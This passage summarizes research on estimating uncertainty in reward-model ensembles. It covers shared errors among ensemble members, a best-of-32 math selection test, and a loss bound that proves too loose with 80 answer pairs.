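*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the model's size and starting point mattered more than other design choices. Models already tuned for reward prediction were better starting points than general ones. But an ensemble whose members all start from the best model also inherits all of that model's errors.

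Afrin and Shihab measured the effect of shared errors on real reward models. In one test, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This figure may be too low, because the test measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four. A second test used school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and an ensemble of five reward models picked one. Compared with single reward models, the ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often and overestimated the quality of its picks much less. But it picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one among the 32 answers. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores did clearly better than a plain average.

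Afrin and Shihab also derived an upper bound on how much an ensemble can lose by picking the wrong answer. The bound uses outside measures of quality to detect errors that the ensemble's members share. With 80 pairs of answers, it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.
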